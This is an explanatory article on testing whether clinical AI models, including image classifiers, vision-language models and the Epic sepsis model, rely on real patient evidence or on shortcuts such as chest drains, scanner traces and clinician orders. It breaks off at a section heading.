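# Verifying That a Clinical AI Model Used Its Input

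## Why average accuracy cannot show that a model used its input

A clinical AI model takes patient data, such as a chest X-ray, a CT scan or a series of laboratory values, and returns an answer that a clinician may act on. Developers usually test it on past cases with known answers and report how often it was right. This accuracy figure does not show whether the model's answers depended on the patient's data. Researchers have found that some models keep most of their score, and sometimes all of it, when the relevant organ is blanked out or the scan is withheld.

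Most of this research concerns two kinds of system. A classifier takes an image or a table of measurements and outputs a score for each disease, for instance 0.83 for pneumonia, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which a score counts as positive. A vision-language model takes images and text together and outputs text, such as an answer to a multiple-choice question or a draft radiology report. A classifier that receives only an image can go wrong only because of something in that image, but a vision-language model can often answer from the wording of the question and the patient's history alone.

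### What the usual scores measure

Accuracy is the share of cases that the model answers correctly. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of tested patients who have the disease. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

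Prevalence affects how to read the other figures. Where 1% of patients have a disease, a program that always answers "no" is 99% accurate. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* describes a classifier with a specificity of 0.97, but at the same prevalence only 12.5% of its alarms would be correct. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, does not reward a constant answer. Always answering "no" gives a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero, which average to 50%.

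All of these measures compare answers with a reference, and a model can reach the same answer by very different routes.

### Four failures on one X-ray

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with sudden chest pain. His X-ray shows a small pneumothorax (a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall) at the top of the left lung. The model outputs "no pneumothorax."

The model may have ignored the image and answered "no" because most questions worded like this one had that answer in its training data. It would then have answered "no" for any X-ray. Or it may have used a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the test data but is not evidence of the disease. Doctors treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" also show a drain. A model that has learned to detect drains would answer "no" here because it finds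 none. A vision-language model may also fabricate, or state a finding that the input does not contain. For example, it might write that the lung markings reach the chest wall on both sides when they stop short on the left. Or the model may have used the right part of the image, the thin line that marks the edge of the collapsed lung, but classified that line as a fold of skin.

Only the misread line is an ordinary diagnostic error, the kind radiologists also make. A model that ignores the image, uses a shortcut or fabricates can also give correct answers. If the man had already had a chest drain, the shortcut would have produced the right answer, and the test would have counted it as a success.

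Experts can seldom tell which failure occurred from the case and the answer alone. In the preprint *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked two radiologists to name the likely cause of the answer in 22 cases, 21 of which were wrong answers by two systems. The radiologists chose the same cause in seven cases, hardly more than expected by chance.

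### Two models with the same score

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the wording alone reveals the answer to 600 of them. Model A ignores the images. It gets those 600 right and guesses the other 400, getting a quarter of them right, so it scores 600 + 100 = 700, or 70%. Model B uses only the images. It reads 600 of them correctly and guesses the rest, so it also scores 70%. Accuracy is s + (1 − s)/4, where s is the share of questions that the model can answer without guessing, whether it gets those answers from the wording or the images.

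Now give both models the wrong images, each question paired with the X-ray of some other patient. Model A still scores 70%. Model B's answers no longer have anything to do with the patients in the questions, and if the four options are right equally often, it falls to about 25%. (It would fall further, to about 10%, if the tester picked only replacement images that call for a different answer. B would then follow the new image in 60% of cases, all of which count as wrong, and score only on a quarter of its guesses.)

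Real models are mixtures of A and B. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared two versions of one vision-language model, one trained further on medical questions without images and the other on medical questions with images. Both scored 63% on a set of radiology questions. With a blank grey image, the text-trained version still scored 51% and the image-trained version 44%, which suggests that the image-trained version relied more on the image. But when each question came with a different image from the same set, the image-trained version changed only 29% of its answers and the text-trained version 42%, which suggests the opposite. The preprint used 100 questions from this set, so the gaps between the versions amount to 7 and 13 questions and may partly be due to chance. Even so, the two versions are hardly interchangeable, despite their identical accuracy.

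Lotfinia and colleagues found larger contrasts when they put 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to eight systems. One of these, a medical language model, received the questions without the images. It scored 55.3%, higher than two systems that did receive the images (47.9% and 46.6%). On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% because it answered "yes" to nearly every question. LLaVA-Med-7B, one of the vision-language models, answered "yes" every time, so it scored 100% on a set of 80 cases of graded difficulty that all had the finding. Three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3% on the same cases. On a set of 200 cases, half of them without the finding, LLaVA-Med-7B scored at chance, while two of the radiologists scored 86% and 82%.

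Balanced accuracy exposes LLaVA-Med-7B because the model always gives the same answer. It works less well where the wording differs from case to case and carries information, as a patient's history does. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models of that year on diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. Part of the score without images is legitimate, since a good clinician can also diagnose many cases from the history. But on 175 questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without the image, GPT-5 still scored 37.7% without it, while guessing among the five options would give 20%. When all four wrong options were replaced with irrelevant ones from other questions, the score without images dropped to 20%, which shows that the clue had been in the original set of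 options.

Accuracy also penalises the safer behaviour of declining to answer when the images are missing. GPT-4o mostly did this on the same 175 questions, so it scored 3.4%, far below chance.

The signals that a user could consult do not show whether a model used its input either. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region a radiologist had marked as the evidence, then compared the correct answers that changed with those that did not. In every system that used the image, average confidence was slightly or clearly lower for the answers that depended on the marked region. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a preprint based on 60 questions from the Italian state medical examination, tested whether a model was more likely to keep its diagnosis under pressure if it had seen the real image. After a model had given its diagnosis, the experimenters falsely told it that others agreed on a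 different one. It abandoned 94.4% of its diagnoses when it had seen the real image and 98.1% when it had seen a blank one. With so few questions, the true difference could be as large as about ten points, but even that would be little use to someone judging a single answer.

### Input use as a counterfactual

A model uses its input when its answer depends on the relevant evidence in the individual patient's data, so that changing the evidence would change the answer. Accuracy does not measure what the model would have answered if the evidence had been different.

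A model's answer can be written as f(e, r, t), where e is the evidence of the disease in the image, r is everything else in the image (the drain, the hospital's marker, the grain of the scanner) and t is the text. If e′ is what the image would have shown had the patient's condition been different, the model uses the evidence when f(e, r, t) differs from f(e′, r, t). If it ignores the image, the answer stays the same however e and r change. If it relies wholly on a shortcut, the answer changes with r but not with e. If it misreads the evidence, the answer changes with e but is wrong in this case. A fabricated finding is a statement in the output that matches nothing in the input. An accuracy test cannot separate these cases because it records only one answer per patient, with e, r and t as they happened to be; separating them requires intervening on the input.

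A model that ignores the image adds no information beyond the text. Among patients with the same text t, it gives everyone the same answer or score, so it cannot rank the sick above the healthy. Lotfinia and colleagues measured this with their text-only model. Its AUROC over all questions together was 0.588, which looks like weak skill, but it was exactly 0.5 within each finding, where every patient came with the same question. The apparent skill arose because some findings were present more often than others in the test.

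When the history and the X-ray both point to pneumonia, a model that uses both may reasonably give the same answer after one is removed. An unchanged answer in a single patient therefore does not prove that the model ignored the evidence. Counterfactual tests need many cases, preferably ones in which the text alone does not settle the diagnosis.

### Dependence on the wrong part of the image

Many studies test a weaker condition. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) calls a model visually reliant if its prediction changes when someone removes the image or makes it uninformative. That intervention changes e and r together. A model that fails this test across many cases is not using the evidence in the image. Dependence on the image is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because a model that reads only the hospital's marker would also pass.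 A Model B whose 600 correct answers all came from such markers would pass too, and its accuracy would also fall to about 25% with the wrong images.

Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021) deliberately built such a case in *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*. They trained a classifier to detect pancreatic cancer on CT, using 82 normal scans from one public collection and 82 cancer scans from another. It reached an AUROC of 0.95 on whole scans. A second version, trained on scans with the pancreas and tumour blanked out, reached 0.97. For a third version, they subtracted neighbouring slices from each other to remove the anatomy and leave only image noise, and this version reached 0.98. A version given only the pancreas scored lowest, at 0.82.

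The dataset is too small for the gap between 0.95 and 0.97 to be meaningful, but a classifier that detects cancer should have dropped to 0.5 without the pancreas. The most likely explanation is that the normal scans came from Philips and Siemens machines and the cancer scans from General Electric machines, with different timing and settings. The researchers could not tell which of these differences the classifier had picked up. All of these classifiers depended heavily on the image. Performance dropped sharply on 116 patients from another source.

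### The patient for whom the answer matters

A patient with a typical diagnosis gains nothing from the model having used the X-ray to reach a correct answer, but a model that ignores the X-ray can miss the patients who are not typical. Suppose 100 people come to a clinic with fever and a productive cough. Ninety have pneumonia, and ten have something else, such as a tumour blocking an airway. A model that answers "pneumonia" from the history alone is 90% accurate and misses all ten. The doctor already knew the history and ordered the X-ray largely to find those ten. If the doctor mistakes the model's answer for a reading of the image, they count the history twice and become more certain without any new evidence.

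Shortcuts can do the same harm, and the chest drain is the best-documented example. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published result for the method. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the cases it had missed showed no drain. The team then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was present. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, the average mostly described patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The untreated cases, which can be fatal, are the ones for which an automatic alert would be useful.

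Newer models have the same problem. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested large models pretrained on medical images, keeping each model fixed and training only a simple classifier on its output. Most detected small pneumothoraces well when the image showed a chest tube, but none did better than random guessing when there was no tube.

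## Image classifiers that read the scanner, the hospital or marks on the skin

A radiologist can see a chest drain on an X-ray and suspect that a model relies on it. Other shortcuts come from how a hospital takes, processes and stores its images, and doctors seldom notice them because they are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

### Pneumonia, COVID-19 and the hospital of origin

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai to detect pneumonia. It reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

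Even the 0.931 overstated how well the network detected pneumonia within either hospital. When the researchers scored the hospitals separately, it reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to separate many of the X-rays with pneumonia from those without it. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861. About 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH, which gives the rule a sensitivity of about 0.92 and a specificity of about 0.80. For a score with only two values, the AUROC is the mean of the two, here (0.92 + 0.80)/2 = 0.86.

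A second network, trained to identify the source hospital, was correct for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Within Mount Sinai, another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers found only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Developing a model for a single hospital therefore does not remove the problem.

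Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia network recognised the hospital, since showing that a network can do so does not prove that this one did. They put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only its split between the hospitals varied. With 5% at both, the network reached 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it reached 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals but only 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is strong evidence that the network used the hospital, since little else had changed. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because the Indiana collection contained only 39 X-rays with pneumonia.

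Many early COVID-19 models had a more extreme version of this problem. In their training data, every COVID-19 X-ray came from one collection and every other X-ray came from a different one, so any difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model using 408 positive X-rays that others had gathered from journal figures and websites, and negative X-rays from the NIH. The model did well on new X-rays from the same collections but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. A model trained on the Spanish data, where the positive and negative cases at least came from the same region, also did badly elsewhere.

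The researchers then tested less troubling explanations. Simpler networks lost as much performance as the complex one, so complexity did not seem to be the cause. The gap also persisted when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it. They checked this because the Spanish patients' labels came from a laboratory test, and those patients might have had milder disease that hardly showed on an X-ray.

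### Ink and stickers on the skin

Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a mole before they photograph or remove it. Mahmood and colleagues recount that Winkler and colleagues tested a skin-cancer classifier on images with and without such markings, and that it gave significantly higher probabilities of cancer when the markings were present. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports that markings next to harmless moles led one classifier to rate several of them as melanomas, which significantly reduced its specificity.

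A shortcut can also make a classifier miss a cancer. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) trained a standard classifier on a public collection of skin images. Coloured oval patches, used for calibrating colour, appeared in 46% of the 19,298 benign images and none of the 2,506 malignant ones. The researchers then removed the patches from benign test images and pasted patches into 361 malignant ones. For each pair of original and edited images, they recorded how far the predicted probability moved and whether the diagnosis changed.

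The researchers used a second network to replace the patch with artificial skin. The classifier had never seen grey boxes, so it might have reacted to the box itself if they had covered the patch with one. As a check, they had the network fill random ovals in images that never had a patch, where the classifier's predictions should stay about the same. They found that the classifier based its benign diagnoses partly on the patches, and that adding patches to malignant images significantly increased the number it misdiagnosed. A melanoma photographed beside a colour patch could be misdiagnosed in the same way.

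### Two machines of the same model

Shortcuts can arise even where hospitals buy identical equipment. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound waves, which doctors can use to map blood oxygen, for instance. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, examined four machines of the same model and found that each left its own traces in the images, such as streaks from broken sensors and ring-shaped noise. They then analysed scans of 295 people taken on two of the machines. Of these people, 153 had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs.

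Even after the researchers corrected the images for the known faults, a network could tell the two machines apart perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. Given only a patch of tissue 3 millimetres square, about 1% of the image, it reached 0.98 using all the laser wavelengths and 0.74 using one. Detecting the disease was much harder than identifying the machine, with an AUROC of about 0.77.

Whether a disease classifier benefits from learning to recognize the machine depends on how patients are distributed across machines. Bender and colleagues measured the association between machine and disease with the phi coefficient φ, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one determines the other. If half the people are ill and each of two machines scans half of them, a φ of 0.5 or −0.5 means that 75% of the people on one machine are ill and 25% on the other. A classifier trained on such data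 did well when the test data had the same imbalance, but its AUROC fell steadily as that imbalance weakened or reversed. When trained at a φ of 1 or −1, it classified people by machine alone. The researchers found bias even at 0.25, which in the same example means 62.5% and 37.5%. A small study with several hospitals could easily have that much imbalance by chance.

Training on balanced data removed the difference in accuracy between the machines, but it required discarding scans, and the network's early layers still carried information about the machine. The two machines were different versions, so two identical ones might differ less. Scans from a single machine can also contain a shortcut. If a hospital scans healthy volunteers first and patients a year later, the ageing of the sensors will correlate with the disease.

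The same group had already reported that networks for this kind of imaging can also use the patient's sex as a shortcut (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025, *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*). In the 2026 data, the images depended more on the machine than on sex. A statistic that is 0 when there is no dependence was 0.440 for the machine and 0.067 for sex before the corrections, and 0.189 and 0.103 after them.

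### Testing at another hospital

The usual safeguard is external validation, which means testing the model on data from hospitals not used in its training. It revealed problems in both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 models. However, a drop in performance does not prove that the model used a shortcut, because the new hospital may have harder cases or label them differently. Zech and colleagues point out that a model can even do better on outside data, for example if the new test set contains only clear cases hand-picked by a doctor.

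A model can also keep a steady score at a new hospital while relying on a shortcut. Chest drains are used to treat pneumothorax everywhere, so a model that detects drains instead of the disease would pass at almost any hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in both of their datasets. If either is also correlated with COVID-19 at the new hospital, a model can use it there and keep part of its score. They concluded that signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance, even though half of that performance remained when the models were tested on data from elsewhere. A small test set can also hide a problem. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on Mount Sinai X-rays alone scored 0.802 there and 0.756 in Indiana, and with 39 cases of pneumonia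 they could not distinguish this difference from chance.

### Four controls on a fracture classifier

Other tests need data from only one hospital. In *Deep Learning for Schatzker Classification on Anteroposterior Radiographs*, Na and Ahn (2026) applied four of them to a network that classifies fractures of the tibial plateau, the top of the shinbone (tibia). Surgeons sort these fractures into six Schatzker types, which help determine the operation. The public dataset contains 421 X-rays of 186 patients from one hospital, and 128 of the patients had a fracture that fits one of the types. An expert had outlined the tibia on the X-rays.

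In the researchers' notation, x is the X-ray, z is the data recorded alongside it, M is a mask made from the expert's outline of the tibia, and y is the fracture type. The image network is f, and g is a simple regression. A(h, T; P) is the balanced accuracy of a model h that they train and test on input T, with the patients split into groups P. Each comparison uses the same P, so a difference in accuracy comes from the model or its input, not from the choice of patients.

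The first control, C1, compares the network with a model that never receives the image:

Δ = A(f, x; P) − A(g, z; P)

If Δ is close to zero, the score is no evidence that the network read the X-ray. The network scored 0.833 at separating patients with a classifiable fracture from the rest, and the regression scored 0.814, a difference well within chance. The regression used data such as the patient's age, the size of the images and whether the file included a CT scan. The rule "no CT, no classifiable fracture" scored 0.785 by itself, because 126 of the 128 fracture patients had a CT in their files, compared with 24 of the other 58. Doctors order a CT when they suspect such a fracture, so the label partly reflects what they already suspected. The same can happen with models that read patient records. The network never received this information and may have recognised real fractures, but its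 score doesn't show whether it did.

Nearly all of the 128 fracture patients had a CT, so whether a patient had one was no longer informative. The network scored 0.345 at telling the six types apart, compared with 0.177 for the regression and 0.167 for guessing. The network's lead over the regression shrank from 0.168 to 0.093 but remained clear when Na and Ahn compared it with the most predictive group of non-image features instead of all of them together.

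C2 splits the X-ray in two. Let m(x, M) be the X-ray with everything outside the tibia set to black, and m(x, 1 − M) the X-ray with the tibia itself set to black. The control requires three scores:

The input to the model f is the tibia alone in A(f, m(x, M); P), everything around the tibia in A(f, m(x, 1 − M); P), and the whole X-ray in A(f, x; P).

C3 deals with a weakness of the black mask. Erasing the tibia leaves a tibia-shaped hole, and the expert who drew its edge knew the diagnosis. The control therefore compares the network that sees the erased X-ray with a regression that sees only a coarse grid of the outline:

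Δ = A(f, m(x, 1 − M); P) − A(g, grid(M); P)

The table gives the scores for the six fracture types.

| Input | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 0.167 |
| Non-image data | 0.177 |
| Outline of the tibia | 0.213 |
| X-ray with the tibia erased | 0.257 |
| Whole X-ray | 0.297 |
| X-ray cropped around the tibia | 0.345 |
| Tibia alone | 0.367 |

The outline alone accounted for about half of what the network could still do without the tibia. This result held for a grid of 16 by 16 squares but disappeared with a finer one. The outline explained almost none of the network's ability to identify type VI, the most severe type and the one it recognised best.

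C4, which has no score, checks whether any of the alterations developers use to enlarge a training set turns one class into another. Na and Ahn had mirrored half of their training images at random. Type IV fractures lie on the inner side of the knee and types I to III on the outer side, so mirroring could make one look like the other. The network assigned 54% of its type IV test cases to one of the outer types. Na and Ahn withdrew mirroring as the explanation after they retrained the network without it and the share was 56%. There were only ten patients with type IV, and the cause of the errors is still unknown.

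All of this is based on one small dataset, and nobody has yet tried the four controls on data where the right answer is known. Each control takes only a few minutes once the main experiment is done. But C1, C2 and C3 involve training new models, so a hospital that has bought a finished product would have to ask the developer for the results.

### Why one mask is not enough

Na and Ahn's network scored highest when it saw only the tibia, clearly above its score on the whole X-ray. With the tibia erased, it kept about half of its advantage over guessing (0.257, against 0.345 for the cropped X-ray). If Na and Ahn had reported only the erased-tibia result, a reader would have concluded that much of the network's performance did not depend on the bone it was supposed to classify.

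Both results can be true because a severe injury also shows in the soft tissue and neighbouring bones. A network can still use these weaker signs when the tibia is hidden, and its score then measures how well it does with them alone. Measuring how much the tibia contributes when it is visible requires the opposite mask, which hides everything else. In the pancreas experiment by Mahmood and colleagues, the score was lower with only the pancreas visible than with only the surroundings visible, which suggested that the model relied more on the surroundings.

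Even a pair of masks cannot show what a particular network uses if the researchers train a new network for each input, as both of these studies did. The scores then show only where in the image the information lies. For example, Na and Ahn could not distinguish the score of the network that received the whole X-ray from that of the network that received it without the tibia. The network with the whole X-ray may have made little use of the tibia, the most informative part of the image.

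To find out what a finished model uses, researchers have to mask the images without retraining the model. Lotfinia and colleagues did this by blacking out the region that a radiologist had marked. The model may react to the black area itself, so Nauta and colleagues filled the masked areas with artificial skin.

### Heat maps

Many developers offer quicker evidence in the form of a heat map (or saliency map), which colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the answer. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Fayaz, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a review of such methods, describes highlighted regions as evidence for a model's decision that clinicians can compare with what they know about the disease.

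The maps that Zech and colleagues made for their hospital-naming network show how one common type works. In its last layers the network divides the X-ray into a grid of 7 by 7 squares and computes a list of features for each. If X(k, i, j) is the strength of feature k in the square at row i and column j, and B(k) is the weight that the network gives this feature when it scores a hospital, then the square's contribution is

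Y(i, j) = Σ B(k) · X(k, i, j) + B(0)

where the sum runs over all features and B(0) is a constant. The map shows Y as colour. Grad-CAM, the method used in the fracture and photoacoustic studies, replaces the fixed weights with gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a feature became slightly stronger.

On some X-rays, the brightest spot on the map was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Hospitals use different tokens, so the token helped identify the hospital, but so did other parts of the image. On average, 36 of the 49 squares were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. The researchers had to subtract the average from each map to make the token stand out, and a reader who saw only the result might wrongly think that covering the token would solve the problem.

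Shortcuts spread over the whole image are the hardest to detect with heat maps. In the photoacoustic study, 3-millimetre patches from the tissue itself were enough to identify the machine. A heat map that highlights the tissue therefore can't show whether the model used signs of the disease or of the machine. The fracture study has a similar problem, because the researchers had cropped the X-rays around the tibia, which put the bone in the middle of the picture. The network's heat maps concentrated there, with 16% of their total in an outer margin that made up 51% of the area. Na and Ahn drew no conclusion from these maps, which covered only 24 patients.

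A saliency map may not reflect the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrawing the map. A map that explains what the network has learned should change beyond recognition. The paper also tested networks trained on shuffled labels, which gave them nothing meaningful to learn. In both tests, some popular methods produced nearly the same map as for a normally trained network, because they mostly trace the edges in the image. Grad-CAM passed, so its maps do depend on the trained network, but they may still highlight the wrong region.

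Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared the regions highlighted in heat maps with outlines that radiologists had drawn around the findings. Every heat-map method they tried matched the outlines less well than other radiologists did. A poor match could mean that the model used the wrong region or that the map misrepresented a model that used the right one, and the map alone does not show which. A good match is also ambiguous, because the map shows where the model found something but not what it found.

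A heat map, like a model's written reasoning, is a claim that needs testing, and it is most useful for deciding what to test. DeGrave and colleagues found that their heat maps often highlighted the left-right markers on X-rays, so they swapped the markers between a COVID-19 X-ray and a negative one. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose with a marker typical of the positive collection and fell with one typical of the negative collection. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, changed the output significantly less.

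The maps also highlighted the shoulders, which radiologists do not use to diagnose COVID-19. When the researchers moved the collarbone region to the top edge of an X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 went up. Patients in the two collections had been positioned differently, and the model had learned to use that difference.

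## A sepsis alert that relied on what clinicians had already ordered

In the fracture study, the presence of a CT scan in a patient's file predicted the diagnosis, because doctors had ordered the scan when they suspected a fracture. Models that read patient records are especially prone to this problem, since records list what clinicians did as well as what they measured. The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

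Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths, so Epic designed the model to warn clinicians before sepsis sets in. The model uses a patient's record to calculate a score between 0 and 100 several times an hour. The University of Michigan's hospital chose to send an alert at a score of 6 or more, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

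The first version of Epic's sepsis model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. One input is antibiotics. If its weight is positive, the score rises when a doctor prescribes an antibiotic, even if nothing about the patient has changed. The way Epic labelled its training data may have made this worse. According to MedCity News (2021), Epic identified sepsis from hospital billing codes and set its onset at the time the clinician intervened. A model trained on such labels learns to predict when doctors will treat someone for sepsis.

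### The 2021 validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Tech Brew (2021) misread the AUROC as meaning that the model was correct 63% of the time. The model sent alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time. The hospital would have had to check 38 flagged patients for each one the alert might have helped.

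Epic replied that the model still helped clinicians intervene early, and that hospital administrators could see its formula and inputs. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said that Epic's analysis defined sepsis and its timing differently but wasn't wrong. Later results from other hospitals were similar on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies and reported an AUROC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals.

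### Scoring only the predictions made before an order

Researchers usually test a sepsis model on the scores it gave before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis, but doctors often act before then too. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. Any score from those hours can benefit from what the doctor has already ordered.

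Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore discarded these scores as well in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, including 3,766 with sepsis. The test needs only the stored scores, order times and patient outcomes, so another hospital could repeat it without access to the model.

1. Choose a definition of sepsis and record the time T at which each patient first met it.
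2. List the orders that suggest a clinician suspects sepsis, and record the time O of the first one. Kamran and colleagues used antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures (which look for bacteria in the blood) and tests for lactate (which builds up when tissue lacks oxygen).
3. Choose a cut-off time c and keep only the scores from before it. If s(t) is the score at time t, the patient's overall score is S(c) = max s(t) for t < c. Taking the maximum mimics the alert, which goes off the first time the score crosses the threshold.
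4. Calculate the AUROC from S(c) with c at discharge, then at T, then at O or T, whichever came first.

Suppose a patient's scores are 2, 3 and 4 until a doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics at two o'clock. The score then rises to 9, and the patient meets the definition of sepsis at three. If the evaluation counts scores up to three o'clock, the model gets credit for an early warning, but if it counts only scores up to the two o'clock order, the highest is 4 and the model has missed the case.

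The table gives the results for the real patients.

| Scores kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All until discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Before fluids were ordered | 0.61 |
| Before the first order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| Before a blood culture was ordered | 0.53 |
| Before the first order for lactate or a blood culture | 0.49 |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 |

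Before clinicians had placed any of the orders, the model flagged 20% of the patients who went on to develop sepsis, and 5% of its alerts were correct. Since 4.9% of all hospitalisations involved sepsis, an alert at that stage gave the doctor almost no information.

Among the single orders, the blood culture made the most difference, probably because doctors order one when they strongly suspect sepsis. Using the fluid order as the cut-off made little difference. Fewer than a third of the patients with sepsis had an order for fluids, and it typically came a few minutes after they met the criteria.

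### How much of the fall is due to the orders

The model's scores before the first order are also based on less data. At that point, the records of patients with sepsis contained a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before the first order, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop might have occurred without any reliance on orders, and the remaining 0.06 is better evidence that its scores reflected doctors' existing suspicion. This is a rough estimate, because the two models differ in other ways.

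Using each patient's maximum score can also distort the result. A patient scored for four days has more chances to reach a high score than one scored for four hours. If a tester stops counting scores at the first order for patients with sepsis but counts them until discharge for everyone else, the AUROC will drop for that reason alone, possibly below 0.5. Kamran and colleagues list order times only for the patients with sepsis, so this may have lowered their final figure. Anyone who repeats the test should compare patients over similar lengths of time.

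The timing in a smaller study supports the idea that the model relied on what doctors had already ordered. Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) describes 21 emergency patients with sepsis, whose doctors typically ordered antibiotics five minutes before the score reached 6.

A more direct test would delete the orders from stored records, leave everything else unchanged and recalculate the scores. This would show how much the scores depend on the orders, whereas the time cut-off shows only how well the model performs before clinicians place the orders.

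### When a clinician's suspicion is a legitimate input

A doctor who orders a blood culture may have noticed that the patient was confused or clammy, even if nobody recorded it. The order is therefore good evidence about the patient, and a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying, or how many intensive-care beds a hospital will need tomorrow, can reasonably use it. Most people who rely on such estimates were not at the bedside, so the order adds information they did not have. A night doctor taking over a ward of unfamiliar patients could benefit too.

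An early warning, however, goes to the clinicians who placed the order. If a doctor orders a culture on a vague suspicion and the order raises the score, the doctor may count that suspicion twice, as with the patient's history in the pneumonia example. Patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis are at greater risk. Hospitals buy early warning systems to catch these patients, but the model may give them a low score because nobody has ordered anything.

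Scores that depend on orders also change when ordering habits change. If a hospital starts to measure lactate in everyone with a fever, a lactate order no longer suggests that a doctor is worried, and a model trained on older records will overestimate the risk. It is fair to test a risk model on everything known at the time of use, but a model sold as an early warning should have to perform well before clinicians place the first order.

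### Epic's reply and the second version

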